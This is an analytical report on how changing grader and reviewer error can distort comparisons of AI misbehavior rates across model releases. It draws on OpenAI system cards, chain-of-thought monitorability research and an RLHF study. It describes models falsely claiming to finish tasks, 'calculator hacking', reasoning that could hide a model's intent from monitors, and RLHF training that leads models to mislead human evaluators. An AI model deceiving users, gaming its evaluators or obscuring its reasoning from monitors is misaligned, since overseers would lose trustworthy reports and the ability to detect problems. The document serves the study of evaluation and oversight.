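# Reviewer error that differs across AI model versions and over time

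## What a comparison of misbehavior rates assumes about reviewers

A misbehavior rate is the share of a language model's conversations in which the model does something its developer does not want, such as deceiving a user or giving dangerous instructions. Developers compare a new model's rate with that of the model it replaces, and cite a lower rate as evidence that the new model is safer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper largely from Meta, that such measurements directly inform release decisions.

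To measure a misbehavior rate, a developer draws a sample of conversations. Reviewers label each one as misbehavior or not, following a rubric, the written rules for what counts as misbehavior. The apparent rate is the number of misbehavior labels divided by the number of conversations. In most of what follows, the reviewers are people, but a developer can instead use a grader, a language model that works from a written prompt. The arithmetic is the same for both.

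The developer wants to know the true rate, which is the share of conversations that count as misbehavior under one fixed rubric, correctly applied. The apparent rate differs from it because reviewers miss some misbehavior and raise some false alarms. Misses lower sensitivity (often called recall in machine-learning papers), the share of real misbehavior that reviewers label as such. False alarms lower specificity, the share of acceptable conversations that reviewers label as acceptable.

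### From labels to a rate

Every misbehavior label lands either on a conversation that deserves it or on one that does not. Real misbehavior that reviewers catch makes up a share of the sample equal to sensitivity times the true rate. Acceptable conversations that they mislabel make up a share equal to one minus specificity, times one minus the true rate. Adding the two gives the apparent rate:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

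In a sample of 10,000 conversations with a true misbehavior rate of 2%, 200 contain misbehavior and 9,800 are acceptable. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% catch 160 of the 200. If their specificity is 99.5%, they also wrongly label 49 of the 9,800 as misbehavior. In total they label 209 conversations as misbehavior, an apparent rate of 2.09%.

The apparent rate is very close to the true rate because the 40 conversations that reviewers missed and the 49 that they wrongly labeled nearly cancel. Precision, the share of misbehavior labels that are right, is only 77% (160 of 209). The apparent rate will stay close to the true rate only as long as the number of each kind of mistake does not change.

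### When reviewers err equally on both releases

Rearranging the formula makes the comparison easier to see:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

The first term is the apparent rate that false alarms would produce even if the model never misbehaved. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for two releases, this term cancels when the developer subtracts one apparent rate from the other. The result is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

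Statisticians call that multiplier Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who argued in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950) that medicine needed an objective way to rate imperfect diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a useless one that flags acceptable conversations at the same rate as misbehavior. J can also be negative, in which case the developer would do better to reverse every label. Collot and colleagues describe a reviewer or grader as a linear filter that scales the true difference by J.

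In the example, J is 0.80 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.795. Suppose the true rate was 3% for the old release and 2% for the new one. The apparent rates are then 2.885% and 2.09%. The apparent improvement is 0.795 percentage points, which is smaller than the true improvement of one point but in the same direction.

*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) took this result from a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb and applied it to disease rates in two populations, such as New York and Chicago. The paper found the result somewhat reassuring, because if both error rates are below 50%, the population with more disease still shows the higher apparent rate. Sampling noise aside, an investigator who knows nothing about the errors will at worst understate the gap. The errors do reduce statistical power, since a smaller apparent gap takes a larger sample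 to detect.

Gullen and colleagues showed that the apparent gap still cannot exceed the true one when investigators also assign some people to the wrong population. The apparent gap shrinks further, but it keeps its direction as long as those mistakes also stay below 50%. These results require each error rate for the disease to be the same in both populations. That is a large assumption for two AI releases, and investigators cannot confirm it from the two apparent rates.

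### When they do not

Error is differential when sensitivity or specificity differs between the two things being compared. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the example of women who work night shifts. They may be less likely to attend breast cancer screening, so doctors may miss more of their cancers. A study comparing their cancer rates with those of day workers would then reflect how often cancers are detected as well as how often they occur.

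In the table, the true rate is 2% in both releases, so any change in the apparent rate is false. The top row shows the old release, and each row below it shows one way reviewers might err on the new release.

| Case | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Labels per 10,000 | Apparent rate | False change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 80% | 99.5% | 0.795 | 209 | 2.09% | |
| Reviewers miss more | 50% | 99.5% | 0.495 | 149 | 1.49% | −29% |
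| More false alarms | 80% | 99.0% | 0.790 | 258 | 2.58% | +23% |
| Both at once | 50% | 99.0% | 0.490 | 198 | 1.98% | −5% |
| Fewer false alarms, slightly more misses | 79.5% | 100% | 0.795 | 159 | 1.59% | −24% |

If sensitivity falls to 50%, the developer can report a 29% reduction in misbehavior that did not happen. If specificity instead falls by half a percentage point, a model that is no worse appears 23% worse. If both fall by these amounts, the apparent rate barely changes, so a stable rate across releases is weak evidence that reviewers stayed the same.

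Monitoring reviewers with a single score such as J can miss changes that distort the comparison. In the bottom row, J is the same as for the old release, yet the apparent rate is almost a quarter lower. A fair comparison requires sensitivity and specificity each to stay the same, or to change in ways that happen to cancel.

Differential error can also make a real change appear to go in the opposite direction. Suppose the true rate rises from 2% to 3% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. In 10,000 conversations, reviewers now catch 150 of the 300 bad ones and wrongly label about 49 of the 9,700 acceptable ones. The apparent rate falls about 5%, from 2.09% to 1.99%, even though the new model misbehaves 50% more often. With these reviewers, the true rate could rise to about 3.2% before the apparent rate showed any increase.

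A bigger sample does not help. With 10,000 conversations from each release, the false decline from 2.09% to 1.49% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points, so it would pass an ordinary significance test. With 100,000, it would pass more easily. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for the reviewers' systematic mistakes.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, defines signed error as false alarms minus misses, as a share of all conversations, and shows that the apparent difference between two rates minus the true difference equals the difference in signed error. The old release in the table has 49 false alarms and 40 misses per 10,000 conversations, a signed error of +9. At 50% sensitivity, there are 49 false alarms and 100 misses, a signed error of −51. The difference of 60 conversations per 10,000 accounts for the entire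 false decline.

Crayton does not claim the identity is new, and traces its general form to epidemiology papers from 1954 and 1977. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross examined how misclassification affects conclusions from the usual significance tests on two-by-two tables. One of his examples was a large mental-health survey, where psychiatrists cannot examine every respondent, so researchers sort people by their answers to a questionnaire. A developer who cannot have an expert study every conversation is in a similar position. In 1977 Copeland, Checkoway, McMichael and Holbrook analyzed how misclassification biases estimates of relative risk, the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. According to the IARC chapter, errors in recording an outcome can bias a result in either direction when they differ between the groups, a less reassuring view than that of Gullen and his colleagues.

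Recent work on language models has found real cases of what the arithmetic shows is possible. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a grader mark two models' answers to mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The same formula applies, although the grader was counting correct answers rather than misbehavior. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the grader's raw labels put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points. Since 0.3 points is practically a tie, it may be fairer to say that the grader created a lead than that it reversed one.

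More worryingly, a developer who tested whether the grader's J differed significantly between the two models would have found nothing conclusive and might have gone ahead. J was about 0.40 on one model and 0.52 on the other, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary, but not sufficient, for assuming equal errors.

Crayton tested the same six models under six kinds of prompt, using 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. An automatic scorer labeled whether each response made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score, and 0.916 would usually be considered good. But the scorer's false-positive rate (one minus specificity) ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the kinds of prompt.

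Those extremes come from small groups, 38 and 21 acceptable responses, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates across the prompts. The stronger evidence is a second sample in which the scorer and a separate language-model rater labeled the same responses. A prompt expressing certainty about the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the rater's, with an interval that included zero. The 7-point difference between these estimates had a confidence interval of 1.3 to 12.8 points. No human supplied reference labels, so neither set can be treated as correct, but the disagreement is enough to make the 9.3-point estimate unreliable.

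Neither author compared successive releases of one model. They showed that a grader's errors can differ enough between models, or between prompts, to matter, and that a good overall score is little evidence against such differences.

### Why specificity matters most when misbehavior is rare

Sensitivity applies only to the misbehavior in a sample, and specificity applies to everything else. At a true rate of 2%, a one-point change in specificity changes the apparent rate 49 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. At 0.1%, the ratio is 999. J gives the two equal weight, so it fell only from 0.795 to 0.790 in the table when the extra false alarms produced a false 23% rise in the apparent rate.

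Serious misbehavior is often rarer than 2%. If the true rate is 0.1% in a million conversations and sensitivity is 80%, reviewers catch 800 of the 1,000 bad conversations. At a specificity of 99.9%, they also mislabel 999 acceptable ones, so the apparent rate is 0.18% and more than half of the misbehavior labels are wrong. If specificity falls to 99.8%, the false alarms double to 1,998 and the apparent rate rises to 0.28%, an increase of about 56% even though the model has not changed.

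A fall of that size is hard for reviewers to notice because it adds only one wrong label per 1,000 acceptable conversations. Yet it adds 999 labels to the total, more than the 800 that reviewers would lose by missing all real misbehavior.

Rarity also distorts comparisons in which reviewer error is the same for both versions. Suppose the true rate of misbehavior halves, from 0.1% to 0.05%, while sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 99.9%. J is 0.799, so the measured difference in percentage points is only about a fifth too small. But developers often quote relative reductions, which are distorted more because false alarms add about 0.1 percentage points to both rates. The apparent rate falls from 0.18% to 0.14%, a 22% decline when the true decline is 50%.

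Work on medical data supports this. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* attributes most of the bias in a two-group comparison to false-positive rates, especially the difference between the groups' rates. It also warns that the errors of real screening tests do not follow simple models and violate analysts' usual assumptions. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a teaching page that draws on Copeland and colleagues, considers an outcome that affects about 5% of the exposed group. A five-percent fall in specificity can leave an observed risk ratio of only 1.2, which would be hard to detect.

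A developer who knew both reviewer error rates for each release could use the formula to calculate the true misbehavior rates from the observed ones. A calibration set is meant to make this possible. At a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, however, the developer would need to know specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### What makes the errors change

Three things can change reviewers' errors between one release and the next. A newer model may misbehave in subtler ways, so that the same people with the same rubric catch a smaller share of it. The developer may revise the rubric, which may change what counts as misbehavior as well as how accurately reviewers spot it. The reviewers may also change, because people join or leave, an automated grader takes over, or the same people gradually become stricter or more lenient.

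Collot and colleagues tested two candidate reviewers on the same 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were real violations. Candidate A had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while candidate B had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 92%. Based on their error counts, A labeled 196 responses as violations and B labeled 116. A developer who used A for the old release and B for the new one would measure a 41% drop in violations even if the responses had not changed.

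Collot and colleagues prefer A, even though B has the better plain accuracy, because A's J is higher (0.61 against 0.49) and it would preserve more of any true difference. That advice is sound for choosing one reviewer to label both releases. However, they acknowledge that their analysis assumes error rates stay stable across the models compared, and that this assumption can fail. A known example is graders that favor the output of related models.

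A reviewer's error rates can also change over time while the reviewer stays nominally the same. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a grader with web access to check whether 31,980 citations written by language models referred to real works. The grader labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, but 49.1% of the next 7,500. The mix of material changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points on any factor of the design. On questions for which well-indexed real sources exist, verdicts of "real" fell from 66.2% to 54.9%. Naboulsi concludes that the grader had become worse at confirming genuine works, which is a loss of specificity if fabrication is the misbehavior. The cause is unknown. The grader's recorded search effort later recovered, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts did not come back down.

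The study's comparisons are probably still valid, because the conditions being compared were spread evenly across the run and the shift affected all of them. Naboulsi detected no difference in the shift over time between stages of model training (p = 0.83) or between prompts (p = 0.12, although an interim test on fewer responses had given 0.04). A further test, which sorted verdicts by the grader's search effort instead of by time, found a difference between prompts. Naboulsi discounts that result because search effort depends partly on the citation being graded, and claims only that the main tests found no differential error at the power available.

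Two releases measured months apart lack this protection. The earlier reviewers judge all of the old model's conversations and the later reviewers judge all of the new model's, so the data can't separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the model. If Naboulsi's first 16,500 citations had come from one release and the next 7,500 from its successor, the same verdicts would have looked like a one-third increase in fabrication.

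## OpenAI's measured misbehavior rates from o3 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI has compared successive models on conversations with real users, using a grader to label the responses. In August 2025 it compared o3 with its successor, GPT-5-thinking (GPT-5 for short), and in June 2026 its researchers published misbehavior rates for four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All of these are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, so OpenAI's graders can check it for signs of deception that the answer alone would not show.

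### Deception in o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. For example, o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it had not. OpenAI ran a grader over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The grader flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5. The rate fell in every category except leaving out citations that the system prompt required, and OpenAI notes that in many of those cases the model had no relevant source to cite.

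OpenAI checked the grader on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%. OpenAI does not say whether the reference labels came from employees, contractors or another language model. It also gives only one pair of figures for both models and does not say which models wrote the conversations in the dataset.

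In the same card, OpenAI gives more detail about a different grader, which looks for factual errors. People independently assessed the claims it had checked and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. No comparable account exists for the deception grader.

### How far sensitivity would have to fall

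Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the share of responses that the grader flagged correctly. Dividing by sensitivity then adds back the deception it missed:

o3: 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 = 4.63%

GPT-5: 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 = 2.03%

Both rates are slightly lower than before, but the decline is still 56% because the same factor multiplies both. The decline would be the same with any other pair of figures, as long as they applied to both rates. The 81% and 84% are therefore useful for estimating how much deception there was, but they are almost no help in judging whether it fell.

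Suppose the true rate did not fall, so GPT-5's was also 4.63%. If the grader's precision was still 81%, it correctly flagged 2.1% × 0.81 = 1.70% of GPT-5's responses. Its sensitivity on GPT-5 would then be 1.70 ÷ 4.63, or about 37%.

| Per 10,000 responses | o3 | GPT-5 at 84% sensitivity | GPT-5 at 37% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged correctly | 389 | 170 | 170 |
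| Flagged wrongly | 91 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed | 74 | 32 | 293 |
| All deceptive responses | 463 | 202 | 463 |

A smaller fall in sensitivity would reduce the improvement but not eliminate it. If sensitivity on GPT-5 were 60%, the true rate would be about 2.8%, 39% lower than o3's.

Fixing precision at 81% is a strong assumption. In the right-hand column, GPT-5 has as many acceptable responses as o3 but fewer than half as many false alarms. This requires the grader to have become more accurate on acceptable responses while becoming much worse at finding deception. If the grader instead raised 91 false alarms on both models, only 119 of the 210 GPT-5 flags would be right, and its sensitivity would have to fall to about 26% for the true rates to be equal. If every GPT-5 flag were right, sensitivity would only have to fall to 45%.

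The grader's 81% precision may not apply to real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is in the sample. If half the conversations in the internal dataset were deceptive, 81% precision would mean the grader wrongly flagged about 20% of the acceptable ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 20% of all responses in real traffic, but it flagged fewer than 5%. So either deceptive conversations made up a small part of the dataset, or its acceptable conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

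Whether the grader's pooled sensitivity of 84% rules out equal true rates for o3 and GPT-5 depends on which models the dataset came from. Equal true rates would require the grader to be about 44% as sensitive on GPT-5 as on o3 (2.1 ÷ 4.8), if its precision is the same on both. Even if the grader caught every deceptive o3 conversation, its pooled sensitivity could then reach 84% only if GPT-5 supplied no more than about 28% of the deceptive conversations. With a larger share, the pooled figure would rule out equal true rates, provided that the examples were as hard to grade as real ones. If the whole dataset came from o3 and earlier models, the 84% is no direct evidence of the grader's sensitivity on GPT-5. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of conversations from each model, and more of it by estimating sensitivity separately for each.

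### Whether such a fall is plausible

The best evidence against a large fall comes from later OpenAI research on monitorability, which is how accurately a grader can predict a property of a model's behavior from what the model writes. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this on tasks where they could establish the right label without reading the chain of thought. For instance, no honest solution could pass the tests in some coding tasks, so a model that passed must have cheated.

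They scored graders by multiplying sensitivity by specificity instead of using F1, because F1 changes with how often a model misbehaves even when the grader's error rates do not. On the tasks without tools, GPT-5 offered a better combination of monitorability and reasoning length than o3. In April 2026, OpenAI added a similar result to the GPT-5 card, reporting that GPT-5's chain of thought was more monitorable than o3's on average across the test environments. If that were also true of ordinary conversations, sensitivity would probably have risen between the two models, and the true decline might be larger than 56%.

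Ordinary deception may be harder to catch than these averages suggest. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool or essential information was missing. Some models claimed success anyway, and in some of those cases the chain of thought contained no sign of the lie. A model can falsely claim to have finished without planning to, so it doesn't need to reason about the lie first. OpenAI had found the same behavior in o3, and it was the only kind of misbehavior for which Guan and colleagues found cases that were truly impossible to detect. In their other tests, the misses seemed to come from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

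An average can also hide a drop in monitorability that is confined to one kind of misbehavior. When the researchers trained a model to be less open about a few topics, monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations. They also note that better-behaved models may misbehave too rarely for anyone to measure monitorability directly. This makes releases harder to compare, because as models improve, developers have fewer examples for checking that the grader would still catch misbehavior.

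Some other results in the GPT-5 card do not depend on reading the chain of thought. OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and found deceptive answers in 87% of o3's responses and 9% of GPT-5's. When it broke the models' browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. The chart answers are easier to grade because a model that describes an image known to be missing is making something up, whatever its reasoning looks like. These results are good evidence that GPT-5's behavior really changed in such situations, but weaker evidence about everyday conversations, because OpenAI had trained it on this kind of impossible task and rewarded it for admitting failure.

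OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity can vary, using a different grader that looks for misbehavior by coding agents inside the company. OpenAI's staff found 21 transcripts they considered clearly serious and 63 they considered borderline. The grader's sensitivity was 97.6% on the clear cases and 69% on the borderline ones. If all of o3's deception had been as obvious as the clear cases, and all of GPT-5's as hard to judge as the borderline ones, sensitivity would have fallen by about 29%. That is roughly half of the 56% fall needed for the two models' true rates to be equal.

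New kinds of misbehavior could distort the measured rates more. To simulate misbehavior that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI removed the description of each known category from the grader's prompt. The grader then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. If a developer counts only the serious ratings, a drop that large could nearly explain the difference in measured rates between models even if their true rates were equal.

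Reviewer error therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole measured decline. The reviewer's detection rate would have to have dropped by more than the difference between clear and borderline cases, in a period when GPT-5's reasoning apparently became easier to monitor. It is much more plausible that the true decline was 40% instead of the measured 56%, and nothing in the card rules that out.

### Four releases with the same graders

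In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a much larger comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to forecast, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave. They took conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. Graders labeled a large sample of these responses, and the forecast was the share labeled as misbehavior. After the release, the same graders labeled real conversations with the new model.

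The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. GPT-5 did all the grading, using fixed prompts that covered 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven categories were unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result.

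The table gives the apparent rates for five of the content categories, per 100,000 responses in real use.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

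Among the deception categories, false statements about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18.

Attaching these rates to the earlier ones would be a mistake. The rates for the eight categories of deceptive or evasive behavior add up to at most 0.95% for GPT-5.2 and 1.13% for GPT-5.4 (less if some responses received several labels), so the summed rate rose by about 19% on the study's own measure. Listing only the GPT-5.4 figure after 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 would hide that rise and suggest steady progress.

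The measurements behind the three figures are too different to form a series. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reused the GPT-5 card's deception categories and added two more. It also changed graders between system cards, and Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on one older test to make them comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

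### What a fixed grader keeps fixed

Because all four releases were graded with the same grader and prompts, changes in the rates can't come from new rules or a new grader. But the grader's sensitivity and specificity can still differ between releases, because they also depend on the responses being graded, as they did for Crayton's scorer, and each release writes different responses.

OpenAI has met this problem in its own tests. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, the share of responses that passed fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5, so the apparent failure rate more than doubled. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The grader had mistaken acceptable translations for misbehavior. Presumably GPT-5.5 produced more of them than GPT-5.4 did, so the grader's specificity fell even though the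 grader had not changed.

In the same card, OpenAI reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts. It suspects that removing personal information from conversations causes false alarms, which may be "differentially affecting" the two models. This is the differential error described in the arithmetic, and OpenAI has promised to look into it.

Both investigations began after a result made the new model look worse. OpenAI does not report searching as hard for missed misbehavior when a rate fell. If a developer corrects false alarms on a new model but not misses, its comparisons will be biased toward showing improvement, even if each correction is right.

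False alarms are fairly easy to check when flags are rare. The apparent rate of hate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A drop in specificity of about 0.02 percentage points would produce that whole increase, and a calibration set of ordinary size could not detect a drop that small. But 39 flags per 100,000 is only about 270 in 700,000 responses. A few reviewers could read all of them and count the false alarms, though finding the misses would mean searching the other 699,730 responses.

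Using GPT-5 as the grader may also have biased the results, because graders are known to favor related models. If GPT-5 grades its own responses more leniently than GPT-5.4's, some of the later increases could come from stricter grading. No evidence shows that this happened here, but using one grader for every release does not prevent it.

### Accurate forecasts do not show that graders are accurate

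Williams and colleagues test their method by comparing each forecast with the rate in real use. The same model writes the responses in both samples and the same grader labels them, so the grader makes roughly the same mistakes both times. Misbehavior it misses in the simulation is also missing from the real-world rate.

If an old model conceals its uncertainty in 200 of every 100,000 responses and the grader catches 80% of these cases, the measured rate is 160 per 100,000, ignoring false alarms. If a new model does it in 400, but more subtly, and the grader catches 40%, the measured rate is still 160. A forecast of 160 for the new model would then look perfect after release, and the developer would report no change even though the true rate had doubled.

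The comparison does test whether the simulation resembles real use. In one failure, the simulation underestimated "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors apparently came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Simulated rates still differed from real ones when the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations.

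The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where an unsafe-content category's rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The forecasts of the size of GPT-5.4's rates, however, were no more accurate overall than assuming no change since GPT-5.2. These results help in deciding whether to trust the simulation, but they don't measure sensitivity.

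A separate automated search for new kinds of misbehavior could in principle find what the 20 graders miss, but it also depends on an assumption about sensitivity. In their plan for the GPT-5.4 test, the researchers assumed that the search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They based this on a run on old data, where the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They call this evidence limited because it rests on a single, fairly common behavior. The episode also shows that a new release can misbehave in a way that existing categories do not describe, which is where OpenAI's coding grader did worst.

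### Rates that change without a new model

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates from week to week while the same model remained in use. For the median category, rates varied more within a release than from one release to the next. Changes between releases were larger only among the most variable categories, those above the 75th percentile. The analysis excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use.

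The researchers caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, so changing it can change how the model behaves. What users ask for also varies over time. Either could change the true misbehavior rate, as well as the grader's errors, since the grader would be judging different material.

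Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 cover about seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A category like self-harm, at 5 cases per 100,000 responses, would produce one or two flags in a typical week, so one flag more or less could double or halve the rate.

Whatever its causes, this variation could make a new release look like an improvement when it isn't, if a developer compares a bad month of the old model with a good month of the new one. For a typical category in this study, a modest difference between two releases is no larger than the change OpenAI would have seen by keeping the old model in place. The variation is less likely to explain the large changes, such as the tripling of false statements about tools.

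### When graders depend on readable reasoning

For the deception categories, the graders in the OpenAI study read the model's chain of thought. Outside researchers usually can't see it, so Williams and colleagues tested how much access to it matters. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Graders labeled the responses with and without the chain of thought, and Williams and colleagues compared the results with the rates in real use.

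The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

This is weak evidence that graders can do without the chain of thought. The real-world rates used as the standard came from graders that could read it, so the test measured how well one set of graders predicted another set's results. It could not reveal deception that both had missed. Much of the error also came from the old conversations. Across all categories, WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Errors of that size would make any effect of the missing reasoning hard to see, especially with only nine categories.

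Graders need the chain of thought to identify some categories of misbehavior. For example, the study defines "fabricated facts" as information that a model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. Without the chain of thought, a grader cannot tell this apart from an honest mistake. Guan and colleagues compared graders against independent labels and found that they did much worse when they saw only a model's actions and answers, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A new model that reasons more briefly could therefore lower the grader's sensitivity even if it doesn't conceal any of its reasoning.

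Williams and colleagues warn that their graders often depend on reasoning that openly reveals what the model intends, and that this could change. Future models might write less legibly, leave out important steps, or learn to obscure their intentions. Any of these would make measured deception fall from one release to the next even if actual deception stayed the same. Human reviewers can also miss more problems after developers train a model on their approval, but a grader that relies on the chain of thought can additionally fail because the reasoning no longer reveals the model's intentions.

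OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 card that GPT-5.5's chain of thought was about as monitorable as those of the other GPT-5 models. Declining legibility therefore probably doesn't explain the changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, at least on average.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease." The article adds that monitorability was also significantly lower at most response lengths when graders had the full context.

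On the same page, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-5, the true rates would be equal if precision were the same for both models and sensitivity were half as high for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI gives no sensitivity for either model there, so readers cannot tell how much of the decline is real.

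Several facts suggest that at least part of the decline is real. Coding agents leave a record of their actions, so a grader can see that a file was deleted whatever the model wrote beforehand. OpenAI also stresses that its findings about undetected misbehavior come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra violated fewer restrictions in its alignment evaluations overall. Still, the flags fell just as the grader's task became harder, so the decline is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if the models were equally easy to monitor. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

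## Human evaluators before and after a model is trained on their approval

OpenAI used a language model to label responses but did not publish the labeling model's sensitivity for each release separately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured human reviewers separately on two versions of a model. They had people judge answers the model gave before and after it was trained on human approval, and compared the judgments with known correct answers.

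In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings for its answers. Ratings can rise because the answers are right more often or because they look right more often, and the experiment could distinguish between these causes.

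### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage and the model's argument.

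For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests.

For each task, the evaluators judged both versions' answers to 250 questions. They didn't know which version had written an answer, no one saw the same question twice, and they earned more money for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had also screened them, keeping 35 of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task and 10 of the 20 for the programming task.

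The models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions with different reward models. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

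### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

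After training, evaluators accepted 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers in the reading task, and 18.3 points more in programming. Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong answers accepted the false positive rate, since they count an answer judged correct as a positive. Someone auditing for misbehavior would count an accepted wrong answer as a miss.

This rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise, the trained version might have seemed harder to judge simply because it failed on harder questions. The restriction leaves only about 100 questions per setup. If the judgments are independent, the 18-point rise in programming has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 5 to 32 points.

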